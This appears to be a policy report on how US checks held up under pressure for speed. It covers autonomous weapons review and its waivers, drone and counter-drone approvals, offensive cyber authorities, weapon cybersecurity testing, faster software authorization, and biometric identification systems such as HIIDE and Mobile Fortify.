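Senior review applies to autonomous weapon systems, with these exemptions:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected;
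- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, by engaging equipment such as incoming missiles in a sudden or massed attack;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by engaging only equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, as a jammer does.

Exempt weapons still need ordinary testing and a legal review. Cyber weapons, mines and unarmed drones fall outside the directive altogether. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer applies.

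The review happens before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding.

| Subject | What officials verify before development | What officials verify before fielding |
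|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows it | Demonstrations have shown that people can exercise it and follow the law of war |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon will keep to the intended time and area, or else stop or ask the operator | Covered by the tests below |
| Risk to others | The design and planned use account for people and things that are not targets | Covered by the tests below |
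| Failure and tampering | The design minimizes both | Protections are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance in those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Operators | Not listed separately | Training is available, and the controls are clear |
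| Pentagon AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | The weapon's use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

If a military need is urgent, any of these four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the requirements. The waiver clause covers both legal reviews, because it applies to the whole section of the directive that contains them. It also covers the paragraph that requires senior approval.

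But the directive separately requires the military services to have lawyers review every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, and it requires realistic testing. Neither duty falls under the waiver clause. On a plain reading, a waiver removes the senior officials' approval and their check that the legal review is finished, but the lawyers still have to do the review. These duties offer weaker protection than they seem to because they are not set by statute. The senior review isn't either, although the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee backed a proposal in 2026 to put it into law.

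Trump's June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about 3 September, to revise the directive. The revision was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text since then, so it is unclear whether the revision is finished or what it changes.

The definitions determine which weapons skip senior review. Just Security points out that some weapons can operate autonomously but count as semi-autonomous because of how the military chooses to use them. Altius drones, made by the defence start-up Anduril, can reportedly find and track a target themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still decide whether to strike. If a commander dropped that step, the same drone would need senior review.

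The phrase "specific target group" is also unclear. Suppose an officer sends a swarm of drones after a particular formation of tanks, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

### Replicator and the trials at sea

In August 2023 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. Hicks had approved the new directive seven months earlier, and as deputy secretary she could waive the senior review it required. In the Associated Press article *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) warned of immense technical and staffing challenges. At the end of the two years, press reports put deliveries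 in the hundreds.

Several uncrewed systems did badly in trials in 2025. Reuters reported that in a Navy test off California that July, one boat stalled and another ran into it, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Weeks earlier, a boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support vessel, throwing its captain into the sea. Reuters attributed both accidents to software failures and human error.

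The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen boats running Anduril's software failed during another Navy exercise in May. In November, according to Reuters, two Altius drones crashed during Air Force trials in Florida. Anduril said such failures are a normal part of developing weapons quickly.

Anduril has a point, because a trial that never produces a failure is probably too easy. These accidents happened in tests, so they don't show that anyone skipped testing. A better measure is whether a failure can slow a purchase. After the accidents at sea, the Pentagon paused a contract with one software supplier, but one of the boat builders was already producing dozens of boats a month. No public figures allow a comparison of how many systems the Pentagon bought, tested and rejected.

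### Small drones as ammunition

Hegseth's July 2025 memorandum, *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, moved decisions about buying and testing small drones down to colonels and Navy captains. The Pentagon would treat these drones as consumable supplies, more like ammunition than aircraft. Buyers still had to obey three acts of Congress, cited in the memorandum, that restrict foreign-made drones.

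Skipping a long test is probably sensible for a drone that costs a few thousand dollars and carries only a camera. The test could cost more than the drones, and troops can throw away the bad ones. The argument is weaker for drones that connect to a military network or carry explosives, since a fault in an armed drone could kill the person launching it.

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme did include a trial by users. In February 2026 it invited 25 companies to Fort Benning in Georgia, where troops would fly their attack drones, and it planned to order about $150 million worth from the winners. A contest like this shows which drones ordinary soldiers can use, but the Pentagon's buyers ran it, so it does not provide the independence Congress wanted when it created DOT&E.

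By September 2026 the programme had sent thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East for the war with Iran, according to the department's release *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026). This count of deliveries does not show how many of the systems worked.

### Faster approval for weapons against drones

Unauthorized drones have also been flying over American bases, sometimes reportedly in coordinated swarms. When Hegseth ordered a new counter-drone task force in August 2025, he said the Pentagon "must focus on speed over process", according to TWZ's *New Pentagon task force aims to accelerate drone defense*. That December he replaced about ten memoranda with one policy that gave base commanders more discretion, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*.

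He then turned to the approvals themselves, in a memorandum dated 28 September 2026. Officials who approve counter-drone systems must treat delay as an operational risk, as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, reported. The department's release, *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), sets out the main changes:

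- An authorization to operate should take days or weeks instead of months, for systems that have already passed tests.
- A military service may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Lawyers should generally finish within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
- If an official has not acted within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's office.

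Much of this removes duplication and leaves the checks in place. Officials may give temporary or conditional approval only when testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable, and the memorandum does not authorize anyone to break the law or compromise public safety. Who decides whether a change is "material" matters a lot, because a software update can change a weapon's behaviour without changing how it looks.

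Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. Officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the counter-drone task force, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. An official with doubts can still refuse, but approving is now easier because refusing requires extra paperwork, which goes to the organization responsible for getting these weapons into use.

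The corrected version also omits a line assigning a deputy general counsel to help coordinate a "fielding review". This change may be only editorial, since Hegseth removed other references to the same lawyer and the duty to carry out legal reviews remains. The Pentagon did not explain the change.

Counter-drone weapons can endanger bystanders. In February 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration abruptly closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, for several hours, and press reports linked the closure to a dispute over a counter-drone laser. By November, federal agencies had signed an agreement to counter unauthorized drones without endangering civilians (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*).

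Directive 3000.09 would add little to these checks, because a gun that shoots down drones over a base would usually qualify for its exemption for defensive weapons. That holds even if the gun picked its own targets, as long as an operator supervised it.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

In mid-2026 Hegseth put the Pentagon's uncrewed systems under a single manager, taking authority from the military services (Scanlon, *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*, 2026). On 30 September he announced a larger change, a new headquarters called Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer. It should overhaul how the Pentagon buys, tests and deploys drones, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Xinhua (*U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"*, 2026). The Pentagon has asked for $74 billion for drones and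 counter-drone technology. Each military service will also set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

A single command could end duplicate reviews and make clear who is responsible for a failure. But if the same command buys, tests and uses the drones, it will recreate the conflict of interest that Congress tried to end in 1983. DOT&E would still oversee the largest programmes, but a purchase of cheap drones may never be large enough to qualify.

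The new command needs authorization from Congress, which gives legislators a chance to require independent testing. The officials setting it up want a first usable version by 1 October 2027 and plan to discuss its powers with Congress by the end of 2026. They wrote in a 30 November memorandum that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress passes no legislation (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

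### Which checks operated?

| Episode | Checks that operated | Checks that came late, shrank or did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed Predator, 1996–2001 | Early assessments, an operational test and DOT&E's report | The operational test followed years of deployments, and DOT&E reported when deliveries were almost complete |
| Armed Predator, 2001 | A treaty review and firing trials at fixed targets | Nobody ran the planned trials on moving targets or an operational test before combat |
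| Uncrewed boats and Altius drones, 2025 | Military trials, which exposed serious faults | Production of some boats was already under way |
| Small drones, 2025–2026 | A trial by users, and statutes on foreign-made drones | Approval moved down to colonels and Navy captains, and the buyers ran the trial |
| Counter-drone weapons, 2026 | Security, safety and legal reviews | Reviewers have less time and must justify delays and refusals |
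| Autonomous Warfare Command, from 2026 | Congress must authorize the command | The Pentagon has not said publicly who will test the drones independently |

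## What happened to approvals and security checks in cyber?

American forces need permission before they disrupt a foreign computer network. The Pentagon's own systems, including the software in its drones, need a security approval before they connect to military networks. Officials have tried to speed up both kinds of approval since 2018, but the two have little else in common. Permission to attack is mostly a foreign-policy judgement that officials make in secret, whereas testers can check a system's security by trying to break into it.

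### Permission to attack under Obama

President Barack Obama set the approval rules in October 2012 in Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*. The directive is still classified, according to Lawfare's *President Biden’s Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations*, but the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked it in 2013.

Under PPD-20, the head of the agency planning an operation had to judge whether it was reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". If it was, only the president could approve it. These consequences included deaths, retaliation against the United States, major damage to property and serious harm to foreign policy or the economy. Planners also normally needed the consent of any country where they expected effects, though the president could make exceptions.

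Planners had to coordinate attacks with other departments, such as State and Homeland Security, and with the intelligence agencies. A disagreement over policy could go to a White House working group, then to a committee of deputy department heads, and finally to cabinet members. No department had a formal veto, but settling an objection could take time.

According to the directive, so many people were involved because an attack on one network can have unintended effects elsewhere. In 2017, for example, Russia's NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk.

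PPD-20 already let the defence secretary respond to an imminent or ongoing attack without waiting for the president's approval if the response was necessary to prevent deaths or severe, lasting damage. The response had to be limited, non-lethal and unlikely to have significant consequences, and the secretary had to report it to the president as soon as feasible. This exception covered only defence, so a commander could not use it to strike first.

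### What Trump changed in 2018

In August 2018 Trump replaced PPD-20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). Critics of the old process said it delayed operations unnecessarily, as CyberScoop reported, while its defenders thought it made officials consider all the possible repercussions. The critics had a practical point, because access to an enemy's network often depends on a flaw that the owner could fix at any time, so a late approval may be useless.

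NSPM-13 is classified, and public accounts of it differ. The National Interest's *More Oversight Won’t Slow Down America’s Fight Against Ransomware* describes it as letting the defence secretary conduct cyber operations without authorization from the president or other agencies. That description is probably too broad. The Washington Post reported in 2018 that the new freedom applied to operations unlikely to cause death, destruction or significant economic harm. In 2020 Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, said the memorandum allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" for time-sensitive operations.

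| Question | PPD-20 (2012) | NSPM-13 (2018), from public accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree? | The president, if significant consequences were likely; usually also the affected country | The president, who could delegate authority in advance |
| Who could object? | Other departments, through committees that went up to the cabinet | Other departments, apparently with less power to cause delay |
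| Who decided? | The president on the riskiest operations; agencies and commanders on the rest | The defence secretary, within the limits of the delegation |

The Biden administration revised NSPM-13 in 2022 to give the White House and the State Department more oversight. It also wanted to stop military operations from accidentally interfering with other government activities. One source quoted in SC Media's *Trump-era cyber authorities to DOD, Cyber Command under review* called the original delegation to the Pentagon "highly unusual".

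Two members of Congress, the Republican Mike Gallagher and the independent Angus King, had urged Biden to keep the memorandum unchanged. In a letter reproduced in WisPolitics' *Cyberspace Solarium co-chairs urge President Biden to maintain cyberdeterrence posture*, they argued that weakening it would signal to adversaries that the United States lacked the will to use its cyber weapons. Gallagher also cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to WisPolitics. The invasion was a reason to have cyber forces ready, but it did not show that consulting the State Department would make them too slow.

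### What must Congress know?

Congress made secret cyber operations easier in section 1632 of the defence authorization act for 2019, which became law in the same month as NSPM-13. The law on covert action normally requires the president to approve an operation in a written finding and inform the intelligence committees. It exempts "traditional military activities", but lawyers disagreed about whether a hidden cyber operation outside a war zone counted as one. Section 1632 classifies clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activities, so the Pentagon can carry them out without a finding.

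A separate law, passed in 2017, requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. Broadly, the law covers operations against countries or groups that the United States is not openly fighting, if the risk of retaliation, detection or unintended damage is at least medium. In 2019, after lawmakers of both parties had struggled to get a copy of NSPM-13, Congress also required new delegations of presidential authority over cyber operations to be reported within 15 days.

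The duty to notify Congress is set by statute, so Trump could not rewrite it as he had the approval process. But the notice can arrive after the operation, when the committees can no longer stop it. They can still ask questions or restrict money for the next one.

### What happened after the rules changed?

The US government has never published a full count of its cyber attacks. The Washington Post reported that in November 2018 US Cyber Command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that had spread propaganda during American elections. Trump later confirmed the operation. The New York Times reported that in June 2019 the command wiped out a database that Iran used to plan attacks on oil tankers. General Paul Nakasone, who then led the command, told Congress in 2021 that it had conducted more than two dozen operations to counter foreign threats to the 2020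 election, but he did not say how many involved attacks.

These reports suggest that commanders used their new freedom. They do not show how many operations PPD-20 would have blocked, or whether the operations changed an adversary's behaviour for long. No major accident has become public, but this is weak reassurance because both attacker and victim often prefer to keep quiet.

The clearest recent changes came in 2026. According to Lawfare, a national cyber strategy published in March promised to use offensive capabilities against adversaries and to encourage companies to help disrupt their networks. On 12 August, Trump signed a memorandum that went further. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) explains that the memorandum allows vetted American companies to spy on and disrupt the networks of foreign criminal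 organizations, under federal direction and control.

The memorandum allows more people to carry out attacks, but the government must still approve them. A company needs express written permission before it disrupts a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*. Part of the memorandum is in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot judge how careful that approval will be. The 48-hour law applies to operations by the armed forces, so it probably would not cover a company working for the Justice Department.

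### How testers broke into American weapons

The Pentagon had meanwhile paid much less attention to the security of its own weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed cybersecurity tests from 2012 to 2017. It found that nearly all the major weapon programmes operationally tested in those years had weaknesses that could stop them from carrying out their missions. GAO did not give a number or name the weapons, so that it could publish an unclassified report.

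The testers mostly used simple methods. They guessed weak passwords, looked up default passwords on the internet, and read passwords that systems sent without encryption. A two-person team needed one hour to get into one weapon system and one day to take full control of it. Another team made operators' screens display a message with instructions to insert two quarters to continue.

Operators often failed to notice the test teams' activity. One team worked inside a system for several weeks undetected. In another test, the intrusion alarm worked, but operators had learned to ignore it because it was always red. When a third team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed on its own.

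Programme officials discounted the results for several reasons. Some said the tests were unrealistic because testers received design details and access that an enemy would not have. The test organizations and the NSA replied that an enemy could spend months or years on a target, whereas testers usually had days or weeks. In one case they had 41 hours. Giving testers information helped make up for the lack of time.

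Other officials pointed to the security controls they had installed, even when nobody had tested the system. This was poor evidence of security, since the systems that testers broke into had controls too. Some programmes had also failed to act on earlier tests. One programme had fixed only 1 of 20 known weaknesses, and the testers used the others to take control of its system again.

Most of the limits of the test results made the weapons look safer than they were. The tests generally imitated attackers of low or moderate skill, and one test team could not attack the contractor's corporate network, which the weapon depended on. However, programmes could still fix a weakness before fielding a weapon, and one test official warned GAO that the time it takes to break in is a poor measure of security.

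GAO blamed this failure on years of inattention, and there is little sign that urgency caused it. Until about 2014, the Pentagon's main policies on weapons barely dealt with cybersecurity, and programme offices tried to avoid assessments because their weapons had no cybersecurity requirements to meet. Slow checks also created risks. One programme was supposed to install software patches within 21 days, but fully testing a patch could take months, during which the weapon kept running with a known flaw.

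### Are the weapons more secure now?

The best recent evidence is mixed. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E judged whether 12 systems could survive the threats they were likely to face. Six could, four could not, and two partly could. Cyber weaknesses were the main reason for the failures. Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems (30%) had passed. The improvement may be real, but 12 systems are too few to show a trend, and the judgements also cover threats other than cyber attacks.

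Some networks and subsystems were still off limits to testers. In 10 of its 28 reports on individual systems, DOT&E lacked enough data to judge at least one of effectiveness, suitability and survivability. A year of tests described in DOT&E's 2023 findings had also shown that relatively simple radio-signal attacks could cause critical disruption.

In May 2025 David McKeown, a senior Pentagon cybersecurity official, told a conference that the department published analyses of weapons' weaknesses but that commanders did not really understand what the weaknesses meant for their missions. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that he wanted to add more analysis of how missions would be affected.

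DOT&E, which looks for these weaknesses, has also lost staff. According to GAO, its cyber assessment programme fell from ten authorized civilian posts in May 2025 to five that June, after Hegseth's cuts, then recovered to nine by January 2026. The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, although part of the drop came from combining entries on the list. Breaking Defense reported GAO's finding that the staff cuts limited the depth and breadth of oversight. GAO did not show that any particular weapon had been fielded with a flaw as a result.

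### Four ways to speed up security approval

The traditional route to an authorization to operate has six steps. Officials decide how serious a breach would be, choose security controls, install them and assess them. A responsible official then accepts or rejects the remaining risk, and staff monitor the system afterwards. A first authorization can take between six months and three years and sometimes adds more than $1.5 million to a system's costs, according to a guide quoted by FedTech (2025). Its writers favour a faster process, but many defence agencies have also called authorization the longest step in developing and deploying software, MeriTalk reported in 2024.

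The simplest reform is reciprocity, in which one office accepts another's security assessment instead of repeating it. In 2024 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks told officials to reuse assessments by default. This saves time and adds little risk when two offices use the same software in the same way. It is riskier if the second office connects the software to different systems, because many of the weaknesses GAO described came from how a weapon's controls were set up.

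Continuous authorization goes further, because an official approves a team's tools and working methods as well as its software. The team can then release updates without seeking a new authorization each time, while automated tests check the code and staff monitor the running system. The Pentagon's rules for software programmes, set out by the Defense Acquisition University, call for additional testing "where appropriate". The DoD CIO's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* presents continuous authorization as a way to keep a competitive advantage and respond to changing threats. It can also let a team repair a dangerous flaw in hours, which would have helped the programme with the 21-day deadline.

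In 2025, the Pentagon launched Software Fast Track for companies that sell it software. Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, said a supplier would submit a list of its software's components and an outside assessor's findings. AI tools would examine this evidence, and software that passed could receive a provisional authorization. The plan would replace much of the manual document review, but it depends heavily on evidence from suppliers and on assessors who may want repeat business from them.

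The broadest of the four is the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September. It requires reciprocity, meaning that officials "will accept" standard security evidence from approved software platforms. Operational testers must also accept automated test results if the results are valid and the test conditions are realistic enough. The instruction does not define how realistic they must be, so a tester and a programme office could disagree about whether a result qualifies.

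The same instruction keeps several checks. Programmes must still plan periodic cyber tests by independent government testers, because automated checks supply only part of the evidence. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the instruction also treats AI-written code as unverified. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change that affects security or safety, and the programme must record which AI models it used. Early prototypes are exempt until they enter operational use or a formal buying programme.

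| Reform | What it removes | What takes its place | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Repeat assessments of the same software | Another office's evidence | An official's decision to accept the risk |
| Continuous authorization | A new authorization for each update | Automated tests and monitoring | Approval of the team and its methods |
| Software Fast Track | Much of the manual document review | Suppliers' evidence, outside assessors and AI tools | A decision by the government |
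| Accelerated Mission Software | Duplicate assessments and some separate tests | Shared evidence and automated results | Periodic independent tests; human review of some AI-written code |

None of these reforms abolishes security review entirely. Reciprocity and Software Fast Track mainly speed up an existing decision. Continuous authorization removes the separate decision on each update and relies on monitoring to catch the problems that decision might have caught. The 2018 change to attack approvals weakened review more, because no automated system could replace the State Department in objecting that an operation would anger an ally.

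Most of the independent cyber tests in the instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* are not required by statute. Any part of the department can ask for an exception through an online portal, and the instruction itself does not list the grounds for granting one.

### Does automated monitoring work?

The old process was weak as well as slow. Officials told GAO in 2018 that the results of attempted break-ins were better evidence of security than paperwork showing that controls were in place. A faster process could also improve security if it replaces paperwork with frequent attacks by skilled testers.

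Federal News Network reports a "general belief" among defence organizations that continuous authorization assesses real-world security much better than the old approval process, because it uses current information about threats. This is plausible, but it is the view of people who have adopted the system, and the evidence for it is thin. No public study appears to have had the same testers attack comparable systems approved under the old and new processes.

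GAO's findings also show that monitoring can fail even when the equipment works. Several weapons in its report logged the testers' activity, but nobody read the logs. Better software could sort the alarms, but someone would still need the time and authority to act on a serious one. Automated scans are also best at finding known kinds of flaw, while a skilled attacker can combine several minor flaws into an attack that no scan was designed to detect.

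Independent testers could find such routes if there were enough of them, but DOT&E warned in its 2023 findings that it needed more teams able to imitate advanced attackers. Some of the tools that most need this kind of test belong to Cyber Command. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E did not have enough data to say whether the command's combined system for cyber operations worked or could withstand an attack. It advised the command to schedule regular tests and repeated recommendations from its two previous annual reports.

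## What happened to accuracy tests and privacy assessments in biometric systems?

Biometric systems identify people by physical features such as fingerprints, irises and faces. They are easier to test than cyber weapons, because a laboratory can run millions of photographs through a matching program and count the mistakes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, has done this for more than two decades. Agencies have been much less reliable at assessing how these systems affect privacy.

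### False matches and false non-matches

Two photographs of the same person are never identical, so a matching program gives each pair a similarity score and accepts the pair if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, which link two different people, but causes more false non-matches, which fail to link two images of the same person.

The harm from a biometric error depends on the task. At a passport gate that compares a traveller with one photograph, a false match admits an impostor and a false non-match delays an honest person. In a watchlist search, a false match can get an innocent person detained, and a false non-match lets a wanted person through.

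Long lists make false matches much more common. Suppose a program has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, and an officer uses it to search for a traveller in a list of 1 million people. The program makes a million comparisons, so the expected number of wrong candidates is:

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

If the errors are independent, the chance of no wrong candidates is about 1 in 22,000. To cut the chance of any wrong candidate to about 1%, the program would need a false match rate of about 1 in 100 million. Real errors are uneven, since people who look alike are more likely to match.

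For this reason, NIST measures searches of lists separately, using two rates defined in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019). The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not on the list that wrongly return someone. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people on the list that fail to find them. Both rates depend on the length of the list and the threshold.

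Investigators sometimes set the threshold to zero. The program then returns the closest faces it can find, however weak the resemblance, so every candidate is wrong if the person in the photograph is not on the list. A person must decide whether any of them is right.

### US-VISIT and the deadlines after September 2001

All 19 hijackers in the September 2001 attacks had entered the United States on visas. Congress responded by requiring biometric checks on foreign visitors. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which opened in 2003, took over the resulting programme, US-VISIT. Congress also demanded faster work on airport passenger screening.

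Some of the pressure to hurry predated the attacks. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2003) notes that a June 2000 law had already set the deadlines. The system had to be running at all airports and seaports by the end of 2003, at the 50 busiest land crossings by the end of 2004, and at the rest a year later. Officials had made little progress in the previous seven years. After the attacks, Congress added a biometric requirement without extending the deadlines.

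Congress also gave NIST a formal role in the Patriot Act of October 2001, which required officials to work with the agency on a standard for verifying visa applicants' identities. NIST tested fingerprint and face-matching programs, and in early 2003 it recommended taking ten fingerprints to search for someone in a database. Two fingerprints and a photograph would be enough to confirm that a traveller was the person who had received the visa.

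DHS first collected two fingerprints per person. GAO reported that the department made this and other choices to meet near-term deadlines, and warned that DHS might have to rebuild parts of the system if later standards differed. DHS began switching to ten fingerprints in 2007.

GAO identified ten sources of risk and called US-VISIT "a very risky endeavor". The programme had to connect about 20 existing systems, some of them unreliable, and alter buildings at more than 150 land crossings. DHS had estimated the cost at $7.2 billion through 2014, but this left out the State Department's biometric visas, which could add up to $15 billion. The programme office had 51 of its planned 115 staff, and many of the 51 were on loan. Three months before the first deadline, DHS had not defined any measurable benefit that the first version should deliver.

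Randolph Hite, who directed the review, told officials, "Get on top of it now, or face the consequences", according to Washington Technology's *GAO sees rising risks in U.S. Visit* (2003). DHS agreed with GAO's recommendations, but the system opened anyway in January 2004. That March, GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004) still described the programme as inherently risky, partly because of how DHS was managing it.

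These checks took place but did not stop US-VISIT. Congress had made GAO's review a condition of the programme's funding, so DHS could not decline it. The privacy impact assessment was still a draft when GAO reported in September 2003, and DHS published a finished version around the time the system opened.

### Handheld devices in Iraq and Afghanistan

Identifying people was harder for soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan than for border officers, because insurgents lived among civilians and often carried no reliable papers. The Pentagon responded by recording people's fingerprints, irises and faces at checkpoints, on patrols and when they applied for jobs on bases. Soldiers could then check a person against a watchlist, and analysts could compare fingerprints from a bomb with those already recorded.

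GAO's *Defense Biometrics* (2012) describes one case from Afghanistan. Troops recorded a man's biometrics in March 2009. Two years later, analysts matched his record to fingerprints on a piece of evidence. When he was enrolled again in November 2011 as a local hire, the system linked him to those fingerprints.

Between 2004 and 2011, American forces in Afghanistan made more than 1.6 million biometric enrolments of more than 1.1 million people, using over 7,000 devices by the end. GAO reported that the forces had identified about 3,000 known enemy combatants, or roughly one for every 370 people enrolled. Some of those matches may have saved lives. But the count does not include people who were detained or lost a job because of a false match, and GAO did not measure how often that happened.

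The Pentagon's director of defence biometrics told GAO that, after the 2001 attacks, the department had put most of its effort into fielding systems quickly (GAO, *Defense Management*, 2008). In February 2008, a military command reported that the Pentagon still had no defined process for testing whether its biometric systems could exchange data. Units had bought equipment that recorded different information in different formats.

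The best-documented exemption was for the Handheld Interagency Identity Detection Equipment, or HIIDE, a portable device with a fingerprint reader, an iris scanner and a camera. The Army began using it in 2005 to meet an urgent need. According to GAO's *Defense Biometrics* (2011), officials said this need exempted the device from the Pentagon's technical standards. The Pentagon was still buying it in late 2009, more than four years after the urgent need that had justified the exemption.

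The exemption weakened the searches that the device was meant to allow. By 2010, HIIDE had produced about 630,000 of the Pentagon's 4.8 million biometric records. Because these records were in the wrong format, computers could not automatically search them against the FBI's 94 million. Officials sent some records, including those of people on watchlists, to other agencies by hand, but a wanted person who was not yet on a watchlist could be missed.

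Network problems and poor management caused other faults. In 2011 the Army found that about 4,000 biometric records connected with its Afghan watchlist had become separated from their names. About 1,800 were still separated that October. Commanders had asked for an urgent repair of the data links in 2009, but withdrew the request in 2011 after more than a year without action. Search results could take 15 days or more, although the design called for data to reach the main database within four hours.

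The Pentagon has fixed part of the testing problem. It now requires independent tests of whether a device meets Pentagon data standards before the device may send records to the main database, according to the online update to GAO's *Defense Biometrics*.

### Who could read the data?

If an enemy captured one of these devices, the people recorded on it could be in danger. An American soldier warned in 2007 that a similar database in Iraq "becomes a hit list if it gets in the wrong hands". In August 2021 the Taliban took over Afghanistan, and The Intercept reported that they had seized HIIDE devices. EFF, a digital-rights group, noted that the military had also used the system to verify contractors and Afghans who worked with American forces.

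Someone who captures a device may not be able to read its data, and public evidence does not establish how many people the Taliban found through captured devices. To check how difficult it would be to get at the data, members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, bought six used devices online, two HIIDEs and four of a newer model, the SEEK II.

None of the devices' storage was encrypted, and the researchers got in with a standard password printed in the documentation. *CCC captures U.S. military biometrics database* (linus, 2022) reported that one device held names, fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of 2,632 people. It was last used between Kabul and Kandahar in 2012. Gizmodo reported that another device, last used in Jordan in 2013, held data on American troops.

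The Pentagon said it could not confirm that the data were authentic because it had not examined the devices, and asked for their return, according to Slashdot's *For Sale on eBay*. The club said it bought another device online two and a half months after reporting the problem.

The club also wrote that the military had recorded the entire Afghan population, but by GAO's figures it had recorded 1.1 million people, about 4% of a population of roughly 30 million. The researchers' main finding was easy to check, however, and the Pentagon's inspector general later confirmed that some devices had no encryption.

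The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Control and Accountability of DoD Biometric Data Collection Technologies* (2023) found that two biometric devices, HIIDE and the 2015 version of SEEK II, lacked encryption. This was partly because of unclear policy. A 2007 Pentagon memorandum required encryption of sensitive data on mobile devices, but the department's biometrics policy did not specify whether that rule applied to biometric equipment. The policy also did not require units to prove that they had wiped a device before disposing of it.

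The US Privacy Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it did not cover most of the Afghans and Iraqis whose biometrics were recorded. Officials told the inspector general that they expected to publish a policy by the end of 2024 that would require encryption and proof that data had been wiped.

Urgency probably explains why devices reached Afghanistan before anyone had settled these rules, but not why the gap remained in 2023, two years after the war ended. The documented exemption for HIIDE concerned data formats and technical standards, so it does not prove that a commander knowingly gave up encryption to save time.

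### Mobile Fortify

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump declared a national emergency at the southern border and described illegal immigration as an invasion. By June, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers had a face-recognition app called Mobile Fortify on their phones. 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* revealed the app that month, using leaked emails.

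An officer points the phone at someone's face or takes a contactless scan of their fingerprints. The app then searches government databases for a match and can return the person's identity and immigration details. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another DHS agency, also uses it. The databases it searches hold more than 1.2 billion face images, and agents have scanned protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

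The case for the app is that officers often meet people who have no papers or give a false name, and searching several databases separately takes time. In DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* for 2025, officials said that the app made identification faster and more efficient, and listed it as deployed and "high-impact". A quick and accurate result could also keep a citizen from being taken to a detention centre.

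The government's own documents make it possible to work out which assessments existed when ICE started using the app.

| Document | Purpose | Status when ICE fielded the app |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy threshold analysis | A short internal form to decide whether a fuller assessment is necessary | Finished in February 2025 |
| Privacy impact assessment | Set out what personal data the system collects and how it protects them | None written specifically for the app |
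| AI impact assessment | Weigh the benefits and risks of a high-impact use of AI | ICE had not finished it |
| Monitoring protocols | Find errors and misuse after fielding | CBP called its own sufficient; ICE was still developing them |

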